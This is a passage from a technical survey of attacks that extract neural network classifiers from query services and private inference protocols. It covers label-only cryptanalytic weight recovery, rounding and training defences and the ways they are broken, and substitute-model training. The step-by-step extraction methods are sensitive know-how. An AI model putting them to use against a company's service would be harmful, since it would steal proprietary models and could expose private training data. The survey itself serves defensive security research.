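and a service that answers only "positive" or "negative". The answer is negative inside a hexagon with corners at (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, −1), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), and positive outside. The edge of the hexagon is the decision boundary, and at every corner one neuron switches. The first neuron switches on the line x₁ = 0, which passes through the corners (0, 1) and (0, −1).

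The client starts with two inputs that have different labels, such as (0, 0) and (1, 1), and uses binary search to find the point between them where the label changes, (0.5, 0.5). A second search finds another boundary point nearby, (0.4, 0.6). The client continues along the line through these two points and checks at each new point whether a tiny step to either side still changes the label. At (−0.1, 1.1) it no longer does, because the output there is 0.1 and all nearby labels are positive. The boundary must have bent before this point, and another binary search finds the corner at (0, 1). This corner is a dual point, meaning that it lies on the decision boundary and is also a critical point of some neuron.

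The client then measures the tilt of the boundary on both sides of the corner. At (0.5, 0.5), a step of 0.01 to the right leaves the boundary and a step of 0.01 down returns to it. The normal vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary, is therefore (1, 1). On the other side of the corner, the boundary is horizontal and the normal is (0, 1). A network with d inputs needs about d binary searches per side.

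Many lines pass through (0, 1), so one dual point does not determine where the neuron switches. A second dual point, (0, −1), fixes the line x₁ = 0 and gives the signature (1, 0). But with only two inputs, any two corners lie on some line, so the client cannot tell which corners the same neuron caused. More inputs remove this ambiguity. With three inputs, the boundary is a surface folded along straight edges, and each first-layer neuron switches on a plane that contains all the edges it causes. Edges caused by different neurons almost never lie in one plane, so if two edges do, the client concludes that the same neuron caused both, and the plane gives its signature.

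In general, the folds have d − 2 dimensions and the switching surfaces d − 1, and the client tests whether two folds fit on one surface by computing the rank of a matrix. The client recovers deeper layers much as in the logit attacks. It maps the dual points and folds through the layers it has already copied, which makes a deep neuron's switching surface flat. Inactive neurons again hide some of the weights, so the client must combine more than two dual points. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues estimate that the number needed grows with the logarithm of the layer's width, if neurons are on and off about equally often.

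### Deciding which side is active

The client still needs the signature's sign. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues find it by measuring distances, because the neuron wiggle relies on changes in the logits, which the client cannot see. From a dual point, the client walks along the boundary in both directions, away from the neuron's switching surface, until a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. On the active side, where the target neuron's change passes through the ReLU, a later neuron tends to switch sooner, so the client records a vote for the side with the shorter walk. It walks past any bend caused by an earlier layer, which it can recognise because it has already copied those layers.

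The √2 estimate for the neuron wiggle also applies here, so later neurons should change about 1.4 times as fast on the active side. The measured ratio was about 1.2. In the third hidden layer of the test network, the active side was faster at 82% of dual points for an average neuron and at 59% for the hardest neuron. If each dual point's vote on which side is active is right only 55% of the time, a majority vote needs about 1,000 points to be right with 99% confidence.

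The test network was a CIFAR10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 neurons, one of 64, and ten outputs, for a total of 935,370 parameters. The attack recovered the signs of all 832 hidden neurons, although 13 needed a second run, and most weights were accurate to 18 bits or more. Recovering the signatures took about 16 hours and the signs 8.5 hours on a 256-core machine.

A client could not have done the same with queries. The experiment computed the boundary's normals from the network's own gradients and did not count the time needed to sort dual points by neuron, which would have taken weeks by the straightforward method. It also assumed perfect copies of all earlier layers. So the result shows that each step of the method works when the steps before it have succeeded.

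### Neurons that almost never switch

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim that the attack has polynomial complexity. The attack needs dual points for every neuron, and a neuron that never switches between on and off has none. Dead neurons, which are always off, can be ignored because they contribute nothing to the output, but persistent neurons, which are always or almost always on, affect later layers.

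They trained networks with 20 layers of weights, 256 neurons wide, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. On random inputs, the probability of seeing a layer's hardest-to-switch neuron in its rarer state fell exponentially with depth. They also searched for a million dual points in these networks, and a neuron that is on for a fraction p of inputs turned up in proportion to 2p(1 − p). So a neuron that is off for one input in a million would turn up about a thousand times less often than one that is off for one in a thousand.

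Leaving out a persistent neuron damages the rest of the attack. Ito and colleagues omitted one from the ninth layer and then recovered signatures in the tenth. Collecting more dual points reduced the error in these signatures at first, but only to a certain level. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker cannot choose the network's width.

The remedy, cross-layer extraction, works because a persistent neuron's ReLU never blocks anything, so the neuron is linear. Suppose such a neuron computes 2x − 1 and the next layer multiplies it by 3. The result is always 6x − 3, so the client can treat it as a direct connection from x to the next layer and find it from that layer's dual points. If a layer has several persistent neurons, the client can recover only their combined effect. On MNIST networks whose fourth layer had 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons, the method found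 the right number of them each time and recovered their combined weights almost exactly.

The objection is therefore stronger against recovering the weights than against copying the network. The copy is wrong only on inputs that switch a neuron it treats as fixed. If there are 13 such neurons and each switches on at most one input in a million, that affects at most 0.0013% of inputs from the distribution the client sampled. However, Ito and colleagues describe both their attack and the one they criticise as entirely theoretical, because both assume dual points without measurement noise.

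### Running the attack on labels alone

Two papers from August and September 2026 speed up the slowest steps. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sorts dual points faster. In the hexagon, the normals on the two sides of (0, 1) are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their difference, (1, 0), gives the weights of the neuron that switches there. This holds in general. A client knows each normal only up to scale, so it cannot subtract them, but the weights lie in the plane spanned by the two normals. Two dual points of the same neuron give two planes that share a line, which the client can check with four vectors instead of the several hundred that the older test needs in a layer of 256. A still faster version estimates the direction of the weights from each dual point separately and compares the estimates. It sorted 2,000 dual points in about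 a minute, while the older test would have needed 847 hours.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) gives a method for recovering signs without further queries. The boundary's normal includes a multiple of the target neuron's weights only on the active side of a dual point. The normal should therefore align more closely with the signature, in either direction, on the active side on average. At (0, 1) in the hexagon, the cosine of the angle between normal and signature is 0.71 on the active side and 0 on the inactive side. At (0, −1) the pattern reverses, with 0 on the active side and −0.71 on the inactive side, because another active neuron's weights partly oppose the target's.

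A single dual point can give the wrong sign, so the client takes about 50, which it already has from recovering the signature, and compares how widely the cosines spread on each side. This comparison fails in trained networks because the neurons' weights cluster in certain directions. Ito and colleagues correct for the clustering using the other signatures in the layer. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, their method recovered 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers, not counting dead and persistent neurons.

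These are the main label-only experiments since 2025, with the information each one used besides labels:

| Work | Network | Information besides labels | Queries | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues | CIFAR10, 935,370 parameters | gradients, source of each dual point, exact earlier layers | not comparable | signatures and signs, layer by layer |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | the same architecture | gradients | 7 million per layer | first-layer signatures, 238 of 256 in the second |
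| Chen, Tang and colleagues | MNIST, 64 inputs, four hidden layers of 64 | none | 21 million, 1.8 billion and 4.9 billion for layers 1 to 3 | signatures of two layers, 26 of 64 in the third |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | LeNet-5, convolutional layers | none | 2.1 billion | all weights, largest error about 10⁻¹¹ |
| Ito and colleagues (2026) | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, four or six hidden layers of 16 | none | – | over 98% label agreement |

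Experiments that read gradients leave out the many queries needed to measure the normals, as the figures from Chen, Tang and colleagues show. Recovering the second layer of the network with 64 inputs took about 300,000 dual points at roughly 6,000 queries each, or about 47 queries per input on each side of the bend. In the CIFAR10 network, each dual point took only about 70 queries because the program read the normals from the gradients. Measuring them at 47 queries per input and side would raise this to nearly 300,000 queries per dual point, about 4,000 times as many.

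Attacks on LeNet-5, a small image classifier, allow a direct comparison between labels and logits. An earlier attack on the same convolutional layers used raw outputs and needed about 160 million queries, so the label-only attack needed about 13 times as many. Those layers have roughly 2,600 weights and biases, which works out to about 800,000 queries per parameter for the label-only attack. Chen and Fan report around 50 per parameter for their share-shifting attack, which also needs only labels. The two attacks were measured on different networks, but a ratio this large means that a client who receives only labels has much to gain from breaking the protocol.

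The last row of the table shows what Ito and colleagues describe as the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. They note that a later version of the 2025 paper also includes a labels-only run, but on an artificial network built to make signs easy to find. The networks Ito and colleagues extracted have only 16 neurons per layer, and there is still no full run on a network close to the size of the CIFAR10 network.

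### Convolutional networks and unknown architectures

In a convolutional layer, neighbouring neurons apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, to different small patches of the input. Chen, Tang and colleagues therefore group dual points by kernel instead of by neuron, so that points from different neurons help recover the same weights. They also handle max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window and so creates additional bends where two values tie for the maximum.

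Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, show that the client can extract a convolutional network without knowing its architecture. A neuron's recovered weight vector is zero outside its patch, so the nonzero entries show the kernel's size, and the distance between patches shows how far the kernel moves at each step. The number of different kernels gives the number of output channels, and bends caused by max pooling show which values share a window. The method works with logits or labels because both attacks produce the same vectors. It recovered the architecture of every network they tested, with few extra queries.

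### Why agreement does not prove that the weights are right

Ito and colleagues measured their 98% agreement on 100,000 random inputs drawn from a normal distribution. A copy can have high agreement and still have the wrong weights. Suppose a client tests copies of the hexagon network on points spread evenly over the square from −5 to 5 on both axes, which has an area of 100. The hexagon covers 3, so a copy that always answers "positive" agrees with the original on 97% of points. A copy whose boundary is the square from −1 to 1 agrees on 99%, yet it has four hidden neurons instead of three, and none of them switches where an original neuron does. If the test points come only from that smaller square, the second copy's agreement drops to 75%. Ito and colleagues also report recovering every neuron except those that are dead or almost dead, which is better evidence than the agreement figure.

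Agreement figures can also depend heavily on what the experimenter can access. Biswas and colleagues reported near-perfect agreement for two small artificial networks, but their pipeline reads even the true weights. With the same access, it reached only 56.40% and 58.29% agreement on two CIFAR10 networks, and it would probably do worse for a client that had only the service's answers.

The 2025 experiment on CIFAR10 looks far more successful, with weights accurate to 18 bits, but it tested each layer on the assumption that the earlier ones were exact. Such a test misses errors that build up from layer to layer and make a complete copy agree less often with the original. The most direct check is to compare the weights themselves, after undoing any reordering and rescaling, in a run that used only labels. Chen, Tang and colleagues did this for the convolutional layers of LeNet-5. Ito and colleagues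 measured whole networks, but only by how often the labels agree.

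## Rounded outputs, fixed-point arithmetic and defensive training

The logit attacks assume 64-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits, but private inference protocols usually work with much coarser numbers. Secret sharing and garbled circuits operate on whole numbers, so the parties convert inputs and weights to fixed point by multiplying each number by a power of two, rounding the result and keeping track of the factor. With 12 fractional bits, the factor is 2¹² = 4,096, and numbers are spaced 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, apart.

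Suppose an input is 1.5 and a weight is 0.7. In fixed point with 12 fractional bits, they become 6,144 and 2,867 (rounded from 2,867.2). Their product, 17,614,848, has 24 fractional bits. To get back to 12, the parties divide by 4,096, which gives 4,300.5, and drop the fraction. The result, 4,300, represents 1.0498, while the exact answer is 1.05. Cryptographers call this step truncation, and a network needs it after every multiplication by weights.

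### How protocols choose their precision

There is no standard fixed-point format. *CrypTFlow2* (2020), a two-party private inference protocol, reports that its predecessor CrypTFlow used 64-bit integers and chose the number of fractional bits for each model by trying settings on validation data. CrypTFlow needed 64 bits because each party truncated by dividing its own share. This takes no communication, but the result is wildly wrong if the shares wrap round in the wrong place. In the example above, this would happen about once in 240 multiplications with 32-bit numbers and about once in a trillion with 64-bit numbers.

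In *CrypTFlow2*, the parties communicate to truncate without errors, so the protocol can use shorter numbers. It tunes their total length and number of fractional bits to the model. The paper acknowledges that these two settings reveal something about the weights, as they do in earlier protocols.

The way a protocol truncates also affects how much a client trying to copy the network can learn by repeating a query. When each party divides its own share, the final digit depends on the random shares, so the 4,300.5 above comes out as 4,300 half the time and 4,301 the other half. A client that sends the same query 100 times and averages the answers can locate the true value to within about a twentieth of a step. Exact truncation returns the same answer every time, so repeating a query reveals nothing new.

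### What rounding does to a measured slope

In the logit attacks, the client estimates a slope by querying two points and dividing the difference between the answers by the distance D between the points. If the service rounds every answer to the nearest multiple of s, each answer can be off by up to s/2, so the difference can be off by up to s and the slope by up to s/D.

With outputs rounded to 12 fractional bits and two queries 0.1 apart, the estimated slope can be wrong by about 0.0024. For the one-neuron toy network f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1), whose slope along x₁ is 6, the estimate would lie between 5.9976 and 6.0024. If the queries are one millionth apart, the estimate is useless because the output changes by only 0.000006, about a fortieth of a rounding step. The two answers are usually identical, which gives an estimate of 0, but about once in 40 tries they differ by a full step,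 which gives 244. In a fixed-point protocol the client could not make this measurement, because two inputs a millionth apart usually round to the same number.

Wide steps solve the problem only if no neuron switches between the two points. This is easy to arrange in the toy network, which has a single neuron. In a network with hundreds of neurons, the regions where the slope stays constant can be much narrower than 0.1.

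A service that returns only labels has no numerical output to round, but the limit on input precision still applies. The client can locate the decision boundary only to the nearest 0.00024, so the tilt it measures between points 0.1 apart can again be off by about 0.0024. The label-only attack on LeNet-5 could not have been as precise with such coarse inputs.

### Rounding the answers as a defence

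In an MIT course project, *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja (2026) tested what happens if a service deliberately rounds its answers. They kept the network itself in 64-bit floating point. The attack of Carlini and colleagues extracted 8 of 9 small networks when the rounding was too fine to matter, and none of the 9 when answers were rounded to multiples of 2⁻³¹, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. That attack depends on output differences of 10⁻¹¹ or less, which this rounding erases.

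Rounding the answers to 2⁻³¹ changed them by about one part in 10¹⁰ on average. Noman and colleagues describe this as below the noise of 64-bit arithmetic, but that noise is much smaller, around one part in 10¹⁶. However, hardly any legitimate customer would notice the change. Rounding the weights protected much less, and the original attack worked even when the weights had 16 bits. A network with rounded weights is still piecewise linear, so the attack recovers the rounded weights. Private inference protocols also round the weights, and this alone gives little protection.

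Noman and colleagues then adapted the attack. A rounded output moves in steps as the input moves along a line, and the number of steps between two points gives the change in output. The adapted attack starts with a short interval around a point and repeatedly quadruples its length until the output changes by at least 64 steps. The slope is then accurate to about 1.5%. To check that no neuron switched inside the interval, the attack queries the midpoint and tests whether its output is about halfway between the outputs at the two ends. If a neuron did switch, the attack shortens the interval. When it cannot fit 64 steps, it accepts as few as four, with a larger error.

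The rest of the attack resembles the original method. It estimates the full gradient at successive points along random lines, collects about 200 gradient jumps, groups those that point in the same direction and takes the median of each group. It finds the signs by trying combinations.

The next table shows how many small networks each attack copied. The adapted attack ran on six networks with one hidden layer, and the original on nine, three of which had two hidden layers.

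| Fractional bits in the answer | Average relative change to answers | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 19 | – | – | 6 of 6 |
| 17 | – | – | 5 of 6 |
| 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 13 | – | – | 0 of 6 |
| 11 | – | – | 0 of 6 |
| 7 | 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

A service with 12 fractional bits would fall between two rows where the adapted attack never succeeded. The successes are also weaker than they look, because Noman and colleagues count a copy as useful if its average error is less than half the average size of the output. A copy that always returned the same number could pass that test if the original network's outputs varied little. The best copies had relative errors of about 10⁻⁴ at 31 bits, far larger than those of the original attack on unrounded outputs, and under 10% at 19 bits.

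The adapted attack also needs many more queries. On a network with 80 inputs, 40 hidden neurons and 3,281 parameters, it used 7.7 million queries at 31 bits and 12.2 million at 17 bits, or about 2,300 and 3,700 per parameter. The copies had errors of 12% and 35%. At 15 bits the error rose to 68% even with 31.5 million queries, so the extra queries did not compensate for the coarser answers. At that precision, an interval long enough to span several rounding steps nearly always crosses another neuron's boundary.

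Noman and colleagues conclude that a company should keep at most 15 fractional bits, and that 7 are safe. Their results on one network, with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 15 neurons, cast doubt on this, because the adapted attack produced copies with errors of 11% to 12% at 31, 15 and 7 fractional bits. Rounding therefore doesn't seem to have limited accuracy there, and the precision at which the attack fails probably depends on the network, especially on how wide its linear regions are.

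### Using all the outputs at lower precision

Rounding only the final output hinders the attacker less than computing the whole network in low precision, which introduces errors in every layer. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, simulated whole-network computation in 64-bit, 32-bit and 16-bit floating point. They also improved the measurement by using every output of the network, where earlier attacks used one.

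Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and −2 and feeds two outputs with outgoing weights 2 and −1. When it switches on, the gradient of the first output jumps by (6, −4) and that of the second by (−3, 2). In both jumps, the ratio of the second component to the first is −2/3. Rounding errors make the two ratios differ slightly, but the attacker can use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to look for the single direction that best fits both jumps. Using both outputs takes no extra queries, because a service that returns logits already returns all of them.

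The test networks had 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons. Every method started from the same critical point, so the experiment covers only the step from a critical point to the neuron's weights and bias. The table gives results for networks trained on MNIST. Each error is the median, over many trials, of the largest error in any weight or the bias, after scaling the neuron's weight vector to length 1.

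| Precision | Usable critical points | One output, method of Carlini and colleagues | All outputs, short intervals | All outputs, long intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 99% | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 97% | 0.0041 | 0.0008 | 0.049 |
| 16-bit | 1.1% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

At 32 bits, using all outputs with short intervals cut the error to a fifth and needed 1,570 queries per neuron instead of about 6,200. At 16 bits, none of the methods tried worked on trained networks. Only about one in a hundred attempted crossings was usable, and even at those the recovered weights pointed about 50 degrees away from the true direction.

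Long intervals made the attack work again on rounded answers, but they made its results worse at 32 bits. They help only if the attacker can tell when an interval crosses a neuron's boundary. At 64 bits, none of 14,400 accepted intervals crossed one. At 32 bits, 44% of the accepted intervals in trained networks did, because rounding errors hid the change in slope.

Fixed-point numbers with 12 fractional bits are much closer in precision to 16-bit floating point than to 32-bit. Between 1 and 2, their step is a quarter of the 16-bit floating-point step and 2,048 times the 32-bit step. The comparison is rough because floating-point steps shrink for smaller numbers, while fixed-point steps stay the same size.

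Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, go further and say that query-only attacks of this kind do not apply to their models, larger convolutional networks that compute in 16-bit floating point and don't narrow from layer to layer. They give this as background to a study of power consumption and did not test it. Abad and colleagues' measurements agree with the part about precision. The attack on LeNet-5 showed that convolution is no longer an obstacle in itself, though it did not show this for 16-bit arithmetic.

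Experiments by Qaiss and colleagues show how low precision protects exact weights. In 16-bit arithmetic, two neighbouring values of a weight often give the same result after rounding. The researchers simulated an attacker who takes noise-free measurements of a signal that depends on the network's running sums. A private inference client sees much less than this. After 150,000 runs, the attacker still had some weights wrong. Getting a copy that matched the original's accuracy took far fewer runs, about 5,000 for a network with eight layers. Coarse arithmetic may therefore hide the exact weights quite well but do much less to prevent a working copy.

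### Training a network to resist extraction

A company can also change the network before it offers the service. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed what they call the first defence against attacks that recover weights from critical points. Their training method adds a penalty for differences between the weights of neurons in the same layer:

loss = original loss + λ · (sum of squared differences between the neurons' weights).

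A larger λ makes the neurons more alike but reduces accuracy somewhat. The reasoning is that similar neurons switch at almost the same inputs, so the attacker sees their combined effect and cannot separate them. Because the attack works layer by layer, protecting the first layer should be enough. The defence adds no computation when answering a query, which is attractive in private inference, where every additional operation is slow.

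For example, take one neuron with weights (3, −2) and outgoing weight 2, and another with weights (3.1, −2) and outgoing weight 1. If both switch between the attacker's two points, the gradient jumps by 2·(3, −2) + (3.1, −2) = (9.1, −6). The ratio is −0.659, which matches neither neuron's own ratio (−0.667 and −0.645). The argument fails if the neurons become identical, although Kurian and Aysu use that case to explain the defence. If both neurons have weights (3, −2) and the outgoing weights stay the same, the jump is (9, −6). Its ratio of −0.667 is correct, and one neuron can replace both in a copy of the network.

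Kurian and Aysu tested 13 networks with up to 100,480 parameters. The existing attack extracted the unprotected versions in 14 minutes to 4 hours, but extracted none of the protected versions within 48 hours. Accuracy on MNIST changed by less than one percentage point. They concede that the defence doesn't improve theoretical security, because the attack still takes polynomial time, but say it makes the search harder in practice.

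Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, found that the defence had worked for a different reason. On six of the protected networks, they made about 1.6 million small steps around the critical points that the attack finds. No step of up to about 3 × 10⁻⁵ crossed the boundaries of two first-layer neurons. The neurons were similar, but their boundaries were still far enough apart for the attacker to measure them separately.

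The attack failed later, when it sorted the measurements by neuron. For a network with 784 inputs, it assigns two signatures to the same neuron if as few as ten of their rescaled entries agree. Similar neurons easily pass this test, and a single false match merges two groups. The protected network with 64 neurons per layer produced 50,074 false matches, which merged all 64 first-layer neurons into one group, while the unprotected version produced none.

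Wu and colleagues fix this by comparing all the entries of two signatures at once. They find the factor that brings the second signature closest to the first, then measure the difference that remains. For example, the signatures (2, 4, 6, 8, 10) and (1, 2, 3, 9, 1) agree in three places out of five when each is divided by its first entry, which a lenient rule might accept. With the best factor, about 1.15, the remaining difference is 65% of the first signature's length, so the two clearly belong to different neurons. The same factor must also make the biases agree, which separates neurons whose boundaries are parallel.

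The new rule raised the share of first-layer signatures recovered from 0% to 100% on all six protected networks, with relative errors of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. The defence was meant to stop the attack at this stage. Wu and colleagues did not recover signs or go on to the deeper layers, so they have not published a complete copy of a protected network.

Their result depends on very small steps, which fixed-point arithmetic does not allow. When they increased the step to 10⁻³, about 1% of the steps crossed two boundaries, rising to 3.4% in the widest network. With 12 fractional bits, a client would often have to use far longer steps. Similar neurons might then be as hard to separate as Kurian and Aysu had hoped. Neither paper tested protected networks with rounded outputs.

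### Attacks on an actual protocol

Carlini et al., Foerster et al., Noman et al., Abad et al. and Wu et al. all queried ordinary models. Neither they nor the label-only papers report recovering weights by queries alone from a running private inference protocol. The evidence that these attacks would work against such a protocol is therefore indirect, and it is weakest for services with few fractional bits.

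Rounding inside the network is one reason to expect more trouble than the MIT study suggests. Suppose 64 hidden values each have a rounding error of up to half a step and reach the output through weights of about 0.5. Together, the errors typically shift the output by about one step, roughly four times the typical error from rounding the output alone. In the worst case, they shift it by 16 steps. The errors usually grow with more layers.

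Fixed-point arithmetic could also help the client, because its integers wrap around when they exceed a fixed size. With 32-bit numbers and 24 fractional bits after a multiplication, a hidden value that rises past 128 becomes −128, and the ReLU's output drops from 128 to 0. The protocol allows an honest client to send inputs large enough to cause this, and the server can't see them. The inputs at which a first-layer neuron overflows lie on a surface parallel to its critical surface, so their position reveals the same weight ratios. The jump in output is far too large for rounding to hide. Floating-point networks have no such jumps, and the published attacks do not look for them. Whether a client could use them to extract the whole network is an open question.

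The number of queries is a more immediate obstacle. The adapted attack on rounded answers needed 12.2 million queries for a poor copy of a network with 3,281 parameters. A customer limited to one encrypted query per second would need 141 days to make them.

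## Training a copy on the model's answers

A client can make a working copy of a model without learning its weights. It sends the service ordinary inputs, records the answers and trains its own network, called a substitute, to reproduce them. This technique is close to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, often to get a smaller one.

Most attacks of this kind follow the same cycle.

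1. The client collects inputs of the kind the service is meant for, such as photographs or patient records without diagnoses.
2. It sends some of them to the service and stores each input with its answer.
3. It trains the substitute on these pairs.
4. It uses the substitute to choose further inputs whose answers should be informative, and goes back to step 2.

### Copying small models

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial platforms, Amazon and BigML. They started with logistic regression, which computes w·x + β and converts the result to a probability with the sigmoid function. The client can undo the sigmoid, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown w and β, and a model with d inputs needs d + 1 queries. Their Amazon model for recognising handwritten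 digits from 0 to 9 had 650 parameters. Copying it took 650 queries, 70 seconds and 7 cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

The equations of a neural network have no such direct solution, so Tramèr and colleagues trained a substitute of the same shape by gradient descent until its probabilities matched the recorded ones. Their main example had 20 hidden neurons, five output classes and 2,225 parameters. The queries were random and could all be sent in one batch.

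| Queries | Queries per parameter | Agreement on test data | Agreement on uniformly random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 0.5 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 1 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 2 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 5 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Half a query per parameter gives twice as many equations as unknowns. Each answer contains five probabilities that add up to 1, so four of them are independent, and the 1,112 answers give 4,448 equations.

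In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues copied a model without enough equations to solve for its exact weights. The target was a face recognition model for 40 people with 412,160 parameters, and they used 41,216 queries, a tenth of a query per parameter. The copy's probabilities differed from the original's by around 0.001. They then used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of the people in the training data. Reconstructing the faces by querying the service directly would have taken about 20,600 queries for one face and about 800,000 for all 40, and the latter is roughly 20 times as many as they needed to copy the model. A company that offers private inference to protect patients' records could leak its own training data in the same way, even if the attacker never recovers the exact weights.

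### Choosing the next query

When the service returns only labels, an answer far from a decision boundary reveals little about where the boundary is. Suppose a model approves a loan whenever a score between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.637, and the client sees only "yes" or "no". Nine queries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 show that the threshold lies between 0.6 and 0.7. If each query instead tests the middle of the remaining interval, nine queries narrow that interval to a width of 1/512, or about 0.002.

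With many input features the boundary is a surface, and halving an interval finds only one point on it. Adaptive retraining, which Tramèr and colleagues tried, uses the substitute to guess where the rest of the surface is. The client trains the substitute on a first batch of random queries, picks new inputs where its prediction is least certain, asks the service for their labels and trains again. For models with a linear boundary, this gave more than 99% agreement after 827 queries on average, compared with 41 for solving equations from probabilities. For neural networks and models with several classes, attacks that used only labels needed up to 100 times as many queries as those that used probabilities.

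In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained substitutes for image classifiers. Substitutes trained on the service's labels for random noise learned nothing useful, probably because noise does not resemble the images the service was trained on. So they started from a few real images, for example ten of each handwritten digit, and expanded the set by Jacobian-based augmentation. After each round of training, the client computes how changing each pixel of an image would affect the substitute's score for that image's label. It then shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of that effect. The client adds the shifted image to the set, and the service labels it in the next round.

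Each round doubles the set, so a client that starts with 100 images has 6,400 after six rounds. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) limits this growth by letting the set double for σ rounds and then adding only κ randomly selected images per round. With n initial images and ρ rounds in total, the number of queries falls from n·2^ρ to n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). For n = 100, ρ = 6, σ = 3 and κ = 400, the client sends 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 queries instead of 6,400.

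Papernot and colleagues wanted adversarial examples rather than an accurate copy. Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes that make a model misclassify them. An attacker who has the substitute's weights can compute such changes easily, and many of them also work on the original. Classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google misclassified 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% of the examples built this way. The number, type and size of the substitute's layers made relatively little difference, so hiding the architecture would not have helped.

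### Copying large image classifiers

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, attacked a model with 193 million parameters. Its developers had trained it on a billion Instagram images, and it identified 84.2% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. The attackers used ImageNet's public images without their labels. In one version they queried the model on a tenth of the images, about 130,000 (0.0007 queries per parameter), and in the other on all 1.3 million (0.007 queries per parameter).

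With 1.3 million queries, the better substitute had the correct class among its top five guesses for 94.26% of test images, but a network of the same design trained on ImageNet's own labels reached 93.70%. The queries added about half a percentage point, and most of the substitute's accuracy came from the images and ordinary training. With a tenth of the images, the best substitute named the right class 64.5% of the time, against 61.2% for training on the public labels alone. This counts as a successful theft in Jagielski and colleagues' sense, because the attacker gets a better model than it could have trained without the service, though one still far below the service's 84.2%. A client with many unlabelled records and no labels would gain much more from the answers.

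Jagielski and colleagues cut the number of queries further with MixMatch, a training method that also learns from unlabelled images. MixMatch trains the network on its own predicted labels for these images and adds altered versions of each image. They tested it on CIFAR10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with ten classes. The table gives the share of test images for which the copy and the original predicted the same class.

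| Dataset | Training method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | labelled images only | 79.48% | 89.87% | 94.71% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 96.38% | 97.45% | 97.61% |
| CIFAR10 | labelled images only | 53.61% | 73.96% | 87.37% |
| CIFAR10 | MixMatch | 88.79% | 91.39% | 93.99% |

On both datasets, 250 queries with MixMatch produced a better copy than 4,000 without it. The original models were right on 97.36% and 95.75% of test images, and the best copies on 97.07% and 93.29%.

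These results depend on the attacker having all the images used to train the original, 73,257 for SVHN and 50,000 for CIFAR10, and lacking only the labels. A client of a private inference service would normally have similar data at best, so the copy would probably be worse.

### Why so few answers are enough

In one version of the ImageNet attack, the service returned only the five highest probabilities for each image, and the copies were about as good as those trained on all 1,000. For 130,000 images, that is 650,000 numbers, or about one for every 300 of the original's 193 million weights, which is too few to determine the weights.

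Photographs make up a tiny part of all possible inputs, and very many different networks give the same answers on them. The client needs to find only one of these networks, and it narrows the search mostly through its own images and training method. The substitute can even have a different number of weights from the original.

Queries per parameter is a misleading measure here, because doubling the size of the original model would halve the figure without making the attack easier.

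### Why training stops short of an equivalent model

Training a network involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the training examples are random, and even the arithmetic on graphics processors can vary slightly from run to run. Jagielski and colleagues used this randomness to test how closely a trained copy can match its original. If two copies trained on exactly the same answers disagree about an input, those answers were not enough to determine the original's output for it, and at least one copy differs from the original.

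The test used Fashion-MNIST and ordinary supervised training, with each run repeated ten times. The original model classified about 90% of test images correctly. Substitutes trained with the same starting weights and order of examples agreed with it on 93.7% of test images, and substitutes with different ones agreed on 93.4%. Agreement was much lower on inputs unlike the training images. On adversarial examples, it was 73.6% with shared randomness and 67.1% without, and on uniformly random inputs it was 65.7% and 60.2%.

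Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the original's exact training set could not exceed roughly 93.4%. That limit is fair for their setting but does not apply generally. The client in the test requests one set of answers and stops. A client could also train two substitutes, find inputs on which they disagree without querying the service, and then query the service on those inputs. Tramèr and colleagues copied a 2,225-parameter network by training, with 99.99% agreement on random inputs. However, they had the right architecture, several probabilities per answer and five queries per parameter, and that many queries per parameter would be infeasible for a network with 193 million parameters.

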